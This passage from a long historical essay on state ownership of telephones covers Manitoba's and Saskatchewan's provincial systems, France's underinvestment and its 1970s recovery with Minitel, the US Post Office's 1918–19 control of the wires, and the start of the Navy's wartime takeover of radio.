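Paterson and his remaining colleague resigned at the government's request, protesting the report's "gross misstatements of fact". Barry took over the system he had just investigated, reorganized it in a month and left. The more important change was the new Public Utilities Commissioner, H. A. Robson, whose approval was required for the system's rates and depreciation charges. In July 1912 he approved the increases shown in the first table. A home line in Winnipeg again cost what Bell had charged and a business line cost 20 percent more, at a time when prices were generally rising.

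Manitoba had bought the telephones because it could not regulate them, but within five years it needed a regulator to protect them from the provincial government. Even Mavor credits Robson with most of the improvement. Robson could make the system set money aside for repairs, but the money went to the provincial treasurer, who spent it. In November 1914 the province was supposed to be holding $1.5 million in trust, including more than $730,000 of telephone reserves. It had about $150,000 in cash and covered the rest with a bank overdraft.

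Public ownership also gave officials a reason to keep competitors out. In 1912 a private power company offered Winnipeg telephone service for $20 a year per home and $40 per business, a third less than the new rates. A city committee refused because the company would compete with telephones the citizens already owned. The offer was less generous than it looked, since a company serving only Winnipeg would not have had to pay for rural lines.

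### Manitoba and Saskatchewan since then

Management became much more stable after 1912. Barry's successor, George Watson, ran the system until 1921, and the next head stayed until 1945, according to the Manitoba Historical Society's *MHS Centennial Business*. The province kept the company until 1996, when Premier Gary Filmon's government privatized it. Bell Canada bought it in 2017, which the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *The Return of Bell Canada* (2016) called the end of a "local success story".

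Alberta and Saskatchewan bought out Bell soon after Manitoba did, but Saskatchewan left most rural lines to the farmers. Federal figures from June 1917, reproduced by Statistics Canada, list 727 telephone operators in Saskatchewan, including 412 co-operatives, and only 38 in Manitoba. Farmers who owned their line had to cover its costs, so ministers had less opportunity to win their votes with a low rate. The provincial system grew into SaskTel, which Saskatchewan still owns.

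SaskTel now competes with Canada's three national mobile companies. When Bell bought the Manitoba company, the federal Competition Bureau concluded that mobile prices were lower wherever those three faced a strong regional rival, as they did in Manitoba and Saskatchewan. The Manitoba company had by then been private for twenty years, so competition explains the low prices better than public ownership does. The finding is almost ten years old and doesn't cover broadband prices or the quality of SaskTel's service.

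## France's state telephone, its long shortage and its recovery, 1889–1990

Unlike Manitoba's ministers, who charged too little for the telephone and built quickly, the French state charged a lot and built slowly. It took over the main private network in 1889 and for about eighty years left would-be subscribers waiting. Then, in the second half of the 1970s, it more than doubled the number of lines in five years. The state owned the network throughout, so ownership alone cannot explain both the shortage and the recovery.

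### Five-year concessions

French governments had treated the telegraph as part of the state since 1794, when the army began sending messages along a chain of hilltop towers with movable arms. The men who relayed the coded signals were often illiterate, according to Chapuis, in *Les télécommunications*, and few could have understood a message. In 1834 the government closed a private line of this kind between Paris and Rouen. An 1837 law made it a crime to transmit signals without permission "by telegraph machines or by any other means" (translated in Marino 2004, *State Traditions in Institutional Reform*). That wording was broad enough to cover the telephone, so the state did not need a court ruling like the one in Britain's Edison case to claim it.

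In 1879 French officials doubted that the telephone would make money and left the risk to private companies. Holcombe (1911), in *Public Ownership of Telephones on the Continent of Europe*, describes five-year licences that cost each company 10 percent of its gross receipts. State engineers built the outside lines and charged the company whatever the telegraph department said they had cost. The state promised neither a renewal nor protection from competitors. Three companies took licences, but Paris would not let three sets of workmen dig up its streets, and by the end of 1880 the companies had merged into the Société générale des téléphones.

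The company had five years to recover its money, so it charged high prices and kept to the big cities. A subscription cost 600 francs a year in Paris and 400 elsewhere, compared with 150 in Switzerland. The state opened some exchanges of its own from 1883 and extended the company's licence for another five years in 1884. By 1888 France had fewer than 11,000 subscribers, more than half of them in Paris.

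The minister in charge, Félix Granet, explained why nobody was building. The company expected the state to buy it out in 1889. The government did not want the company to build, because every new line would add to the purchase price. Parliament would not pay for more state exchanges until it knew who would own the network. Granet proposed a 35-year monopoly with agreed rates, after which the network would pass to the state free of charge. The Chamber of Deputies rejected this in March 1889.

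By then officials had begun to worry that the telephone would cut into the telegraph's revenue. A telephone line between Paris and Brussels, opened in 1887, had taken much of the telegraph's business. The telephone receipts more than made up for the loss, but nobody could promise the same on other routes. In a report, the deputy Georges Cochery complained of the company's prices and argued that only state ownership would fully protect the telegraph's revenue. Parliament voted for the purchase in July.

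### The seizure and the price

The company refused to leave. It presented a secret agreement, signed by Granet in July 1886, that resembled the lease Parliament had just rejected. The government took the exchanges by force on September 1, 1889. In *Société générale des téléphones c. l'Etat* (1891), the Conseil d'Etat, the highest administrative court, dismissed the company's claim under the agreement and held that a minister could not sign away the state's exclusive right to carry messages without Parliament's approval.

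The argument over the price lasted until 1896. The company claimed 18.9 million francs, the government offered 5.1 million, and the court awarded 11.3 million including interest. That comes to about 1,340 francs, or £53, for each subscriber the company had in 1888. Britain paid about £25 a telephone, though the French figure includes several years of interest and the British purchase came a generation later.

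### Towns lend the state its network

The takeover provided no money for new lines, but the city of Limoges had offered in 1888 to lend the state about 18,000 francs, without interest, to build an exchange for 50 subscribers. The subscribers would pay for their own lines and instruments, plus an annual fee. The state would repay the city from the receipts in about two years, leaving it with a working exchange that had cost the Treasury nothing. Parliament extended the plan to the whole country in 1889 and to long-distance lines in 1890.

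It worked well at first, and the number of exchanges rose more than tenfold in five years. In Nîmes, a businessman named Maurice Nègre persuaded 32 people to subscribe. The exchange opened in March 1892, and the local lenders got their 14,000 francs back within a year. A line to Paris was harder to get, and opened only in 1896, after the city and its department had put up 105,000 francs as their share. The department also considered connecting its smaller towns, but gave up when the state asked for 431,000 francs.

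Holcombe admired the plan's use of local knowledge but thought it was bound to fail as the network aged. A town paid the interest on its loan and received none of the later profit. It might accept those terms to get its first exchange, but it had little reason to lend again when the switchboard filled up or wore out, since the state now owned the equipment. A town also would not willingly pay for a trunk line that mostly served other places. Chapuis, drawing on work by Y. Stourdzé, describes the result as a collection of short circuits without a strong long-distance network to connect them.

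### Profits without investment

In 1892 Parliament abolished the separate telephone budget it had created three years earlier. Marino attributes this to a doctrine that the state should have a single budget. Subscribers' fees now went into general revenue, and the administration had to ask for construction money every year in competition with all other government spending. French governments had been running deficits since 1836. Deputies wanted the profits from the post, telegraph and telephone to help reduce the deficit, and were reluctant to spend them on switchboards.

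In 1894 the Chamber's budget commission cut the administration's requested spending increase by a tenth, and a few pages later in the same report it blamed the administration for not asking for more.

Alexandre Millerand, the minister responsible from 1899 to 1902, reported in 1900 that the telephone was making a good profit. Its high rates, he said, served "as a dike against the too rapid increase" of subscribers, whom the exchanges had no room for. He asked Parliament for capital, but it refused. The journal of the chambers of commerce, whose members used the telephone more than anyone, told him to look for savings instead.

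In 1903 the socialist deputy Marcel Sembat predicted a crisis that would force the state to spend 30 or 50 million francs in a hurry, and therefore badly. The crisis came in 1905. Over the next twelve months the only line between Paris and Marseille failed 204 times, for more than 14 hours on average, so it was out of order for about a third of the year. The largest Paris exchange had 17,650 lines on equipment designed for 16,000. In 1906 the government gave the post, telegraph and telephone service 19 million francs from a loan it had raised because of a crisis in Morocco. Officials had to finish the work by the end of the year or risk losing the money. The chambers of commerce, which had by now changed their minds, told Parliament to invest properly in the telephone or hand it to someone who would.

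Just before the First World War, France had about 7 telephones per 1,000 people. Britain had more than twice as many per head and Denmark six times as many.

### From one war to the next

When the US Army arrived in 1917, it found the French telephone network too small for its needs, so its Signal Corps built a separate one. Almost a third of the Corps's personnel came from AT&T and other American telephone companies. John and Laborie (2019), in *'Circuits of Victory'*, report that the Corps's operators connected a call in 12 seconds, while French operators before the war had taken 40 to 60. A French officer complained that the Americans could routinely telephone from Koblenz to Brest, while Prime Minister Georges Clemenceau, in Paris, struggled to reach Marshal Foch in Kreuznach.

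AT&T's publicists presented the network as a victory for private enterprise. As John and Laborie point out, this was an odd lesson to draw from a project that an army had supervised. A wartime military budget also removed the constraint that had held back the French administration.

The comparison still embarrassed the French. The administration published an ambitious plan for long-distance lines in 1920, but it stalled between officials and deputies. In 1921 the Chamber debated selling the network. Parliament chose a milder reform in 1923, giving the post, telegraph and telephone their own budget, attached to the main state budget, so that their receipts no longer went into general revenue.

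The reform did not end the shortage. The administration paid for much of its long-distance cable with German war reparations and then, from 1935, with money from the defence budget. It kept asking towns for advances. After the Second World War, Chapuis writes, the government ranked telephones for the public last and left them out of the priority projects in its first economic plans.

By the late 1960s roughly one French household in seven had a telephone, and applicants commonly waited a year or more for a line. In a popular sketch by the comedian Fernand Raynaud, a man in Paris cannot get through to Asnières, a suburb a few miles away, until he asks to be connected through New York.

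### The recovery

The government started with financing. In 1967 it set up the Caisse nationale des télécommunications, a fund that borrowed on French and foreign bond markets to pay for the telephone network. From 1970 it also allowed private finance companies to buy equipment with investors' money and lease it to the administration.

The telephone network gained enough political backing after Valéry Giscard d'Estaing became president in 1974. Gérard Théry, the new head of the telecommunications directorate, persuaded the government to make the telephone a priority in its 1976–1980 economic plan, at a cost of roughly 100 billion francs. The directorate had gradually been becoming more independent of the postal side of the ministry. It now gave its regional managers targets for adding lines and pressed manufacturers to lower their prices.

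| Year | Main lines (millions, approximate) | Lines per 100 people | Average added per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4 | 8 | – |
| 1975 | 7 | 13 | 0.6 million |
| 1980 | 16 | 30 | 1.8 million |
| 1985 | 23 | 42 | 1.4 million |
| 1990 | 28 | 49 | 1.0 million |

The plan's budget came to about 11,000 francs for each line added between 1975 and 1980, including the cost of exchanges, long-distance links and replacing old equipment. Chapuis cites a survey from the early 1980s in which about 85 percent of people aged 15 and over had a telephone at home, and more than 80 percent were satisfied with the service.

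#### CNET and digital exchanges

The state also had a strong research laboratory, the Centre national d'études des télécommunications (CNET), founded in 1944. In the 1960s its engineers at Lannion, in Brittany, worked on digital switching. A digital exchange measures a caller's voice 8,000 times a second and turns each measurement into a number. It can send the numbers from many calls in turn along one wire, so it does not need a separate metal path for each conversation. In 1970 an exchange using CNET's design went into service at nearby Perros-Guirec. It is usually considered the first digital exchange to serve ordinary subscribers. The French company CIT-Alcatel manufactured the design as the E10.

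CNET's invention did not cause the recovery, however. Most of the lines added in the mid-1970s ran to older electromechanical exchanges. In 1976 Théry's directorate also ordered partly electronic exchanges, of the kind AT&T had introduced in 1965, because it doubted that digital ones would be ready in large enough numbers. It moved decisively to digital equipment only towards the end of the decade. The long shortage then helped, because it had left France with relatively little old equipment to replace. By 1990 most of the French network was digital, while Britain still had Strowger exchanges in use.

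### Minitel

As the waiting list shrank, the directorate needed new uses for its lines. It chose Minitel, a terminal with a small screen and keyboard that connected to the telephone line. Trials began in 1980 and 1981. The directorate lent the terminals to subscribers for free, at first to replace the printed directory, so companies offering services soon had a large audience.

The billing system, introduced in 1984, mattered just as much. A user dialled a short number and typed the name of a service, and the charge for the time appeared on the telephone bill, so nobody had to give a card number or open an account. The directorate kept part of the money and paid the rest to the company that ran the service. Newspapers had feared losing their advertising, so the government at first reserved the system for the press to appease them. Some papers earned a good deal from erotic chat lines. By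 1990 France had more than five million terminals, and people used them to book trains, check bank accounts and order goods, years before most of the world could do so online.

In 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that Minitel, a purely national network with limited technology, could hold back newer applications. This is plausible for households, since a family that could already book a train on a free terminal had less reason to buy an expensive computer. French internet use did lag in the late 1990s. But France had largely caught up by the mid-2000s, so if Minitel delayed the internet, it was probably by a few years. The catch-up came after France Télécom had to rent its lines to competitors. Cave, Genakos and Valletti (2019), in *The European Framework for Regulating Telecommunications*, credit this kind of market opening with lower prices and faster adoption across Europe.

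An earlier decision may have done more harm. In the 1970s Louis Pouzin, at the state's computing institute, built an experimental network called Cyclades. It cut messages into packets that could each take their own route, an approach that the internet's designers adopted. The telephone administration preferred to set up a fixed path for each connection, and it built Transpac, a network that worked this way and later carried Minitel's traffic. The government stopped funding Cyclades. Transpac was a sensible choice for an owner that wanted reliable, billable connections, but no French competitor was allowed to try the other design.

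### Ownership or budget rules?

Critics blamed state ownership from early on. *Les téléphones en France*, published in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, argued that the state had killed the telephone by turning it into a public service. The years before 1889 offer this argument little support, because the private company had connected fewer than 9,000 subscribers in a decade. But the company had operated under five-year licences, which would have discouraged almost any investor. France never tried a long private concession with controlled prices, so nobody knows how well one would have worked.

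The case for blaming the budget is stronger. Germany and Switzerland also had state telephones, and before the First World War they had about three times as many per head as France. The Swiss treasury advanced the money for new lines, and the telephone service repaid around 15 percent of its capital each year out of receipts. Even Webb called Switzerland a brilliant exception. When France nationalized electricity after the Second World War, it gave the new state company wide freedom to borrow, but according to Chapuis, nobody at the time suggested doing the same for the telephone.

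Still, the formal rules do not explain everything. The telephone had shared in a separate budget since 1923, yet the shortage lasted another half-century. It ended only when the administration could borrow heavily and a government wanted to end it. By then, incomes had risen, equipment was getting cheaper, and years of waiting lists guaranteed customers for almost every new line. Some of the growth of the 1970s would have happened under any owner, though probably not as fast.

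Ownership and budget rules are also linked, since a private company does not need a vote in Parliament to install a switchboard. Millerand explained the problem in 1900, but the state took almost seventy years to act on it, partly because the paying customers it left waiting could not go to a competitor. State ownership worked well in France when the telephone service had money and autonomy, but for most of the period the state had no pressing reason to grant either.

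Success also made the telephone a tempting source of money again, and in the 1980s governments used its revenue to support the post and the electronics industry. The 1990 reform was partly an attempt to limit this. The bill before the Sénat gave France Télécom its own board and a multi-year contract with the state covering prices, investment and the use of profits. The state remained the sole owner and had to agree to each new contract.

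## The United States runs the wires for one year, 1918–1919

The United States government took over the country's telephones and telegraphs at midnight on July 31, 1918, and gave them back exactly one year later, whereas the French state kept its telephones for about a century. Janson and Yoo think the American episode shows why governments struggle to run an industry that needs constant new capital and whose technology keeps changing. But AT&T's own managers ran most of the network throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome the government caused.

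### Fifty years of proposals

By 1914 members of Congress had introduced more than 70 bills for a government telegraph. Committees had backed the idea sixteen times, but none of the bills became law.

Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the business. Annual growth in the number of telephones rose from 6 percent to 20 percent. By 1902 more than half of American cities with over 5,000 people had competing companies. AT&T tried to outbuild its rivals, but its prices and profits fell so far that in 1907 J. P. Morgan's banking group took control and made Theodore Vail president. Vail ended the price war by buying competitors or dividing territory with them. He also accepted state regulation of rates, which AT&T had long opposed.

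In December 1913 AT&T settled an antitrust case by promising to stop buying direct competitors, connect independent companies to its long-distance lines, and sell its stake in Western Union, the largest telegraph company. The agreement became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, after the vice president who negotiated it. Many historians consider it ineffective. Janson and Yoo counter that the number of lines AT&T bought fell every year from 1913 to 1916. The agreement came too late to explain the fall in 1913, but the Justice Department had been pressing AT&T to limit its purchases since 1912. When AT&T made its promises, the independents still had about 45 percent of the market.

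Postmaster General Albert Burleson still wanted the Post Office to own the whole system. President Woodrow Wilson lost interest after the Kingsbury Commitment, so Burleson proposed smaller takeovers, first in Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. In March 1918 a House committee approved a bill to take over the telephones of Washington, D.C.

By then the government was also running the railways, which it had taken over in December 1917 when war traffic brought them close to collapse. The telephone network had suffered no such breakdown. Congress had authorized the railway takeover in 1916 and later passed a detailed law on paying the owners.

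### How the takeover passed

On July 2, 1918, a House committee heard three witnesses, all cabinet members who already favoured permanent government ownership. Their testimony, reprinted in the Federal Communications Commission's *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), contains little evidence of an emergency. Secretary of War Newton Baker said that taking the wires was not a military necessity "at this minute", though it might become one the next. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels called the measure a war necessity, but said "it ought to last forever" when a member asked how long it should last.

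Burleson told the committee that nobody should use the war to impose a pet policy on the public. He later predicted that the wires would probably never return to private control if the government ran them as well as it ran the mail.

Burleson's main evidence about spies came from France. General John Pershing, the American commander there, would not tell anyone outside the military where units were moving, so the army had taken over the delivery of soldiers' mail. Burleson offered this as a reason for government control of the wires. But one committee member pointed out that the people Pershing had refused to trust were Burleson's own postal workers. Pershing's rule was a reason for the army to handle military messages and did not support Post Office control of the wires.

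The threat of a strike was more concrete. The Commercial Telegraphers' Union was trying to organize Western Union's workers and had called a strike for July 8, but it backed down at the labour secretary's request. The next day Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, told a Senate committee that he saw no need to take over the telegraph and even less need to take over the telephone. But he had said publicly that he would prefer government control to yielding to the union.

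AT&T did not testify. According to American Heritage's *The Business of America* (2025), nobody invited it, and Kingsbury later said that both committees had refused to admit him. The company's attitude toward the takeover is uncertain. The Federal Communications Commission's staff found no record of the company taking a position, yet their preface states that it did not oppose the takeover.

During the House debate, Representative Martin Madden, a Republican, noted that Wilson had not asked for the power himself and said no member would refuse him if he did. Supporters then produced a letter from Wilson, and the House passed the resolution by 222 votes to 4. In January its sponsor, James Aswell, had proposed permanent government operation in a bill that died in committee, but he now told members they had no reason to fear permanent ownership. Wilson gave assurances that he would use the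 power only if the telegraph workers went on strike.

On July 16 Wilson signed the resolution, which let him take over telegraph and telephone systems whenever he judged it "necessary for the national security or defense". On July 22 he proclaimed that he was taking over every such system in the country (President of the United States, 1918). Galbi's *Government Takeover of All Telephone Systems* (2010) finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified the takeover, and the hearings support that view. The union had called off its strike two weeks before the proclamation. Wilson may have feared that the union would change its mind again, but his proclamation does not mention a strike.

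The resolution also required control to end when the president proclaimed that the peace treaty was in force. But the Senate later rejected the Treaty of Versailles, so the government could legally have kept the wires until 1921.

### AT&T stays in charge

The takeover covered about 53,000 telephone companies, by Galbi's count, though fewer than a thousand took in at least $10,000 a year. *America* (1918), a cable report in New Zealand's *Hawera & Normanby Star*, put the network at about 22 million miles of telephone wire, and the Post Office had no staff who could run it.

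Burleson formed a Wire Control Board with two of his officials and David Lewis, a former congressman who had campaigned for a postal telephone. He then ordered every company to carry on as before. When he summoned Vail to Washington, there was speculation that Burleson would dismiss him, but the two became friends and Vail became his confidential adviser on telephone matters.

Vail had told Burleson to set the payment himself, but AT&T wrote the proposal after long talks between the two sides, and Burleson accepted it the next day, October 5. The government would cover the system's running costs, taxes and interest, and AT&T's usual dividend of $8 a share. It would also allow 5.72 percent a year for wear on the plant, and AT&T would keep collecting a fee of 4.5 percent from its local companies. If revenue fell short, the Treasury would pay the difference, so AT&T's shareholders took almost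 none of the risk.

Unlike Manitoba's early telephone accounts, the contract counted depreciation from the start, so any loss would show up at once.

In December Burleson handed daily operation to a new board made up entirely of industry executives. Its chairman, Union Bethell, was AT&T's first vice president. The board also included another AT&T manager, one member from Western Union and one from the independent companies. In March 1919 AT&T's acting chief engineer, comptroller and general counsel took charge of the matching departments for the Bell companies, and AT&T paid their salaries. American Heritage aptly describes the Post Office as having in effect hired AT&T to run AT&T's old business.

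### Higher rates and a loss

AT&T had struggled for years to get rate increases through one state commission at a time. Burleson could approve them for the whole country.

| Date of order | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 28, 1918 | New connection charge of $5, $10 or $15, depending on the monthly rate | To save labour and materials in wartime |
| November 18, 1918 | Connection charge cut to $3.50 | To cover the average cost of connecting a subscriber |
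| December 13, 1918 | Long-distance rates raised by about 20 percent, with discounts at night | To meet higher costs and make rates uniform |
| March 19, 1919 | Local rates raised by about 14 percent in AT&T's system | To reduce the deficit |

The connection charge remained after the emergency that had justified it ended. Burleson first called it a military measure to discourage new orders while copper and workers were scarce. A week after the armistice, he accepted that this reason no longer applied, but he kept a smaller charge on commercial grounds. One of his officials later told Congress that it stopped steady subscribers from paying for businesses that moved often. That argument is fair but unrelated to the war, and AT&T had wanted such a charge long before 1918.

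Burleson's order halved the long-distance rate after 8:30 in the evening and cut it by three-quarters between midnight and 4:30. The discounts made economic sense. A network needs enough lines for its busiest hour, and most of them stand idle at night, so it needs fewer lines if some daytime callers wait until night.

The public noticed the increases more than the discounts. People had expected lower rates from an owner that did not seek a profit, and Aswell apologized to Congress for his resolution. Yet telephone rates rose less than most prices. Consumer prices rose about 37 percent from mid-1917 to mid-1919, while AT&T valued all of Burleson's increases at about 12 percent of its revenue.

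State regulators objected that Washington had no right to set local rates, and courts in ten states blocked some of the increases. One case went to the Supreme Court. According to the Federal Communications Commission, AT&T's lawyers prepared the government's arguments but stayed in the background. In June 1919, almost seven months after the fighting stopped, the Court ruled 8 to 1 for the government. It held that the war power covered local rates and that judges could not review whether the president had used his discretion wisely.

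AT&T's system still fell about $13 million short of what the contract guaranteed. The company waived $4 million of the shortfall, and the Treasury paid the rest. Galbi puts the payment at $9.2 million, roughly 3 percent of a year's revenue, and says another $5.2 million was set aside for other telephone and telegraph companies.

Kingsbury told Congress that the government lost money because rates did not rise as soon as expenses did, and called this "the whole story". The figures support him: AT&T valued the rate increases at $40 million over a full year, about three times the shortfall. But most of that was from higher local rates, which came only in the last few months of government control, and the courts held up some of those increases until June.

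### Strikes, mergers and ocean cables

Government control did not prevent strikes. Burleson had told Congress that workers on government wires should not belong to any outside organization, by which he seems to have meant unions. In September 1918 he appointed a committee on pay that included Julia O'Connor, a leader of the Boston operators. The following April she led a telephone strike in five New England states. Burleson called a strike against the government impermissible and warned that meeting the Boston demands nationwide would cost more than $50 million a year. The operators won a raise within a week. Telegraph workers went on strike in June.

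Prices were rising so fast that private owners would probably have faced strikes too. But with the Post Office in charge instead of AT&T's shareholders, a union that struck over money was also defying a government that denied its right to strike. Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, suggested that Burleson was well suited to succeed some of the world's former dictators.

Burleson also shared Vail's belief in a single national telephone system. Within weeks of taking over, he told competing companies to draw up plans to merge wherever the public wanted it and the law allowed. He appointed two executives to negotiate the terms, including Kingsbury, who five years earlier had promised that AT&T would stop buying its competitors. Burleson approved 34 mergers in all. In November he offered an alternative, saying he would order long-distance companies to connect, where practicable,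 with local companies that had no long lines.

The ocean cables were the clearest case of the government using an emergency power to pursue an older aim. On November 2, nine days before the armistice, Wilson signed a proclamation taking over the cables, but Burleson's order assuming control is dated November 18, a week after the armistice. Critics accused the government of using the war as a pretext. Burleson said a recent cable failure had shown the need to move messages freely between cables and land lines. This was a sensible engineering argument, but it applied equally in peacetime. He said his wider goal was a unified national system.

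In 1915 an officer of Clarence Mackay's telegraph company asked Congress for government ownership as protection against Western Union. Mackay later refused to combine the operations of his Commercial Cable Company with those of its competitor, Western Union. In December 1918 Burleson removed him from the management of his cables and put Western Union's president in charge of them. When the company kept resisting, Burleson also stripped its remaining officers and directors of their authority.

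Burleson's position also raised fears of censorship. When the *New York World* tried to send an article attacking him, the telegraph companies at first refused to carry it. Galbi does not say that Burleson ordered this, but the managers now answered to him, so they had a reason to protect him even without an order.

### Did control make the wires safer?

Janson and Yoo's history mentions no case in which the takeover caught a spy or stopped a leak. That does not prove there were none, since secret work leaves few public records and the government held the wires for little more than three months before the armistice. But it is hard to see how the takeover would have made the wires safer. The same operators worked the same switchboards under the same managers, so an enemy agent employed at AT&T before the takeover would still have been there afterward.

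A spy could do the most harm by sending messages abroad, and the government was already monitoring those. Daniels told the House committee that the Navy had been censoring the ocean cables under the president's orders while private companies still owned and ran them.

The best-documented protection was a law of October 29, in which the U.S. Congress (1918) made it an offence to tap a government-controlled line without authority or to interfere with its operation. Burleson argued that private companies had never been able to offer customers such protection, and he doubted that Congress could protect local calls on private lines. He may have had a point about the limits of federal power at the time, but states could also pass laws against tapping, so this kind of protection did not depend on who managed the network.

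The companies had also cooperated with the armed forces before the takeover. In a successful three-day test in May 1916, the Navy used AT&T's lines to connect all its bases and ships. John and Laborie report that the heads of several Bell companies met that November to plan for war, five months before the United States entered it. Government control might still have helped if a strike had cut off the army or its suppliers, but no such strike took place between the takeover and the armistice.

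### Why Congress gave the wires back

The armistice removed the reason for control, but Burleson tried to make it permanent. On November 29, 1918, he drafted a statement for Wilson that urged Congress to keep the wires and buy them. Burleson (1918), in *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, valued AT&T's system at $1.2 billion, the other telephone companies at up to $400 million and the telegraph companies at up to $185 million. For the telegraphs he relied on the purchase option of 1866. He was right that this option was still open, because the law let the government buy at any time after five years had passed. Janson and Yoo mistakenly say that it expired after five years.

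Burleson claimed that the purchase would pay for itself in about 25 years, because the government could borrow more cheaply than the companies could raise money and use the difference to pay off the debt. At the 4.25 percent the government was then paying on war bonds, the debt would be paid off in that time if the companies' capital cost them about 6.6 percent. Kingsbury said that new capital cost AT&T nearly 7 percent, but much of its older debt was cheaper, so Burleson's figure was optimistic. Burleson also ignored that investors charged the companies more because they might lose their money, a risk that taxpayers would take on under public ownership.

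In December the chairman of the House Post Office committee, a Democrat, introduced a resolution to begin negotiating purchases. By the end of January most of the committee wanted to return the wires by December 31, 1919. Democrats still controlled Congress, so Republican hostility cannot fully explain the outcome, although the Republicans who took over that spring were eager to complete the return.

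In May 1919, after Burleson had raised both long-distance and local rates, Vail asked for the return of the wires. When the Supreme Court upheld the increases in June, AT&T stepped up its campaign to get the wires back and asked to keep the higher rates for another year. The Federal Communications Commission's staff suspected that the company had waited until it had what it wanted. The order of events fits that suspicion, but the armistice and the unpopularity of the rates also made May a natural time to ask.

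Hardly anyone argued for keeping the wires under government control. The independent companies wanted to return to their own plans, and state regulators wanted their power over rates back. Joseph Hayes of the Association of Western Union Employees said that telegraph workers, unlike railway workers, strongly favoured private control. Western Union had set up his association to keep the independent union out, so his statement is weak evidence of what the strikers thought, though they disliked Burleson too. Even Burleson's deputy said he did not oppose returning the wires to the companies.

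Burleson's last request was for a law letting telephone and telegraph companies merge with federal approval, but Congress left this out of the act that Wilson signed on July 11. The act returned the wires at the end of the month and let the new rates stand for up to four months.

### What lasted

AT&T's share of the country's telephones rose from about half in 1907 to 80 percent by 1934. Historians usually attribute this to natural monopoly or weak antitrust enforcement. Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson was also one of the main forces behind the return to monopoly. They point out that AT&T's acquisitions jumped in 1918 and fell again after the government gave up control of the network.

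The timing fits, but AT&T bought relatively few lines. Their own chart shows that it never bought more than 175,000 in any year between 1912 and 1921, in a country with nearly 12 million telephones. Purchases had also begun to rise in 1917, before the takeover. Many independents had run out of unserved territory and did not want an expensive fight with AT&T in the cities, so they asked for permission to trade territory with it, and the Justice Department agreed. In 1921 the independents joined AT&T in supporting the Willis-Graham Act, which removed the antitrust barrier to telephone mergers. Burleson's orders probably gave mergers official respectability, but they directly account for only a little of AT&T's growth.

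Janson and Yoo's claim about the start of universal service is better supported. Burleson applied the Post Office's practice of charging everyone the same price, whatever it cost to serve them. His uniform long-distance rates made callers on busy city routes pay more than their calls cost and rural callers pay less. In the 1920s state commissions adopted the same principle for rates within their states. Vail had been promising universal service for a decade, but Burleson built the subsidy into national prices. A regulator with enough authority could also have set these rates.

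The takeover also hurt the cause it was meant to advance, government ownership of the telephone, which never again came close to passing. In their 1920 platform, Republicans boasted of having ended government control. AT&T had been campaigning against government ownership since 1914, and its war record helped its case. John and Laborie note that in 1918 the company made a silent film about its wartime work, *Whispering Wires of War*, with help from the government's Committee on Public Information.

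### What one year can show

Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation works best when technology is stable and the network needs little new investment. The telephone met neither condition. They cite the difficulty of raising capital without selling shares and governments' tendency to protect what they already have. France's long shortage of telephones supports the point about capital much more than the year of American government operation does.

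AT&T's engineers kept making the important choices about technology while the Post Office was in charge. Capital also remained available. The government held back new connections during the war, but AT&T was installing telephones in large numbers by early 1919, still under Post Office control. The loss came mainly because rates rose later than costs. Private companies under state regulation had the same problem, as Kingsbury admitted when he asked Congress for help with rates after the wires returned to private control.

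The Federal Communications Commission's staff, who were building a case against AT&T in the 1930s, blamed the poor results on the compensation contract and the way Burleson organized control. They saw no evidence of government inefficiency, since the same people ran the system before, during and after. Their account makes the company look more calculating than the documents prove. It also understates the government's responsibility, since Burleson chose both the contract and the organization. But they were right that the year did not test how well a government could run a telephone system.

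The trial was also so short that even a capable telephone department would have had little to show by July 1919. The Post Office had expected to hold the wires for at least three years, and a new exchange or trunk line takes years to plan and pay off. Burleson also had to deal with wartime inflation and, in his last few months, a Congress that wanted him out.

The year is more useful as evidence about temporary possession. Congress granted the power before any emergency had happened and let the president decide when one had. The officials who received the power had wanted to take over the wires for years, and the courts would not question their judgement. Public anger over rates and strikes ended their control long before the legal time limit would have. Returning the wires was easy because the shareholders still owned the companies and the managers had never left.

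## The US Navy takes over radio, 1917–1920

The US Navy took control of American radio in April 1917, more than a year before the Post Office took over the telephone. Unlike the Post Office, the Navy already had its own engineers, operators and stations. Radio was also much newer than the telephone, and was still mostly wireless telegraphy, which carried Morse code to ships and across oceans.

The Navy already had reasons to distrust the industry. According to *The Navy and the Patent Situation* (Howeth, 1963), part of a history by a retired Navy captain, Guglielmo Marconi's American company would only lease equipment to the Navy in 1899, and the lease barred communication with other makers' sets. Other manufacturers would sell, but their receivers could not withstand the vibration on destroyers, and in 1913 the Navy decided to design its own. By then American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British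 company, was the only important radio operating company left in the country.

### A power written into every licence

The U.S. Radio Act of 1912 made every station's licence subject to the president's power, in war, public peril or disaster, to close the station or let a government department run it, "upon just compensation to the owners". President Wilson therefore needed no new law in 1917. On April 6, he ordered the Navy to take over the stations it needed and allowed it to close the rest (Office of the Historian, *Executive Order No. 2585*, 1917).

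Soon after the war, the Navy counted 59 commercial stations that it had taken over. Its engineering history, *Radio Telegraphy*, gives a figure of 67 coastal stations, but this includes those it closed. The Navy paid the owners of established stations according to their earnings and the value of their property, and paid a much lower rent for small stations that it closed. Amateurs had to shut down completely. White notes in *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)* that private citizens could not legally keep even a working receiver.

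Daniels, the Navy secretary, wanted much more than wartime control. Daniels (1917), in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, a letter he marked "Do not send", called radio a natural government monopoly. His reason was interference, not the cost of building a second network. Two stations that transmit on the same wavelength in the same area can drown each other out, so he argued that nobody could succeed unless somebody controlled all transmissions. He was right that radio needed a regulator, but a regulator can assign wavelengths without owning stations, and Congress eventually chose that solution.

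### The patent deadlock

The most important new device in radio was the vacuum tube, a glass bulb with almost all the air pumped out. John Ambrose Fleming's version, whose patent Marconi owned, had a hot filament and a metal plate. Current could flow between them in only one direction, which made the tube useful for detecting radio signals. Lee de Forest then added a wire grid between the filament and the plate. A small voltage on the grid changed the current as much as a far larger one on the plate would, so the tube could amplify weak signals. In the right circuit, it could also generate radio waves.

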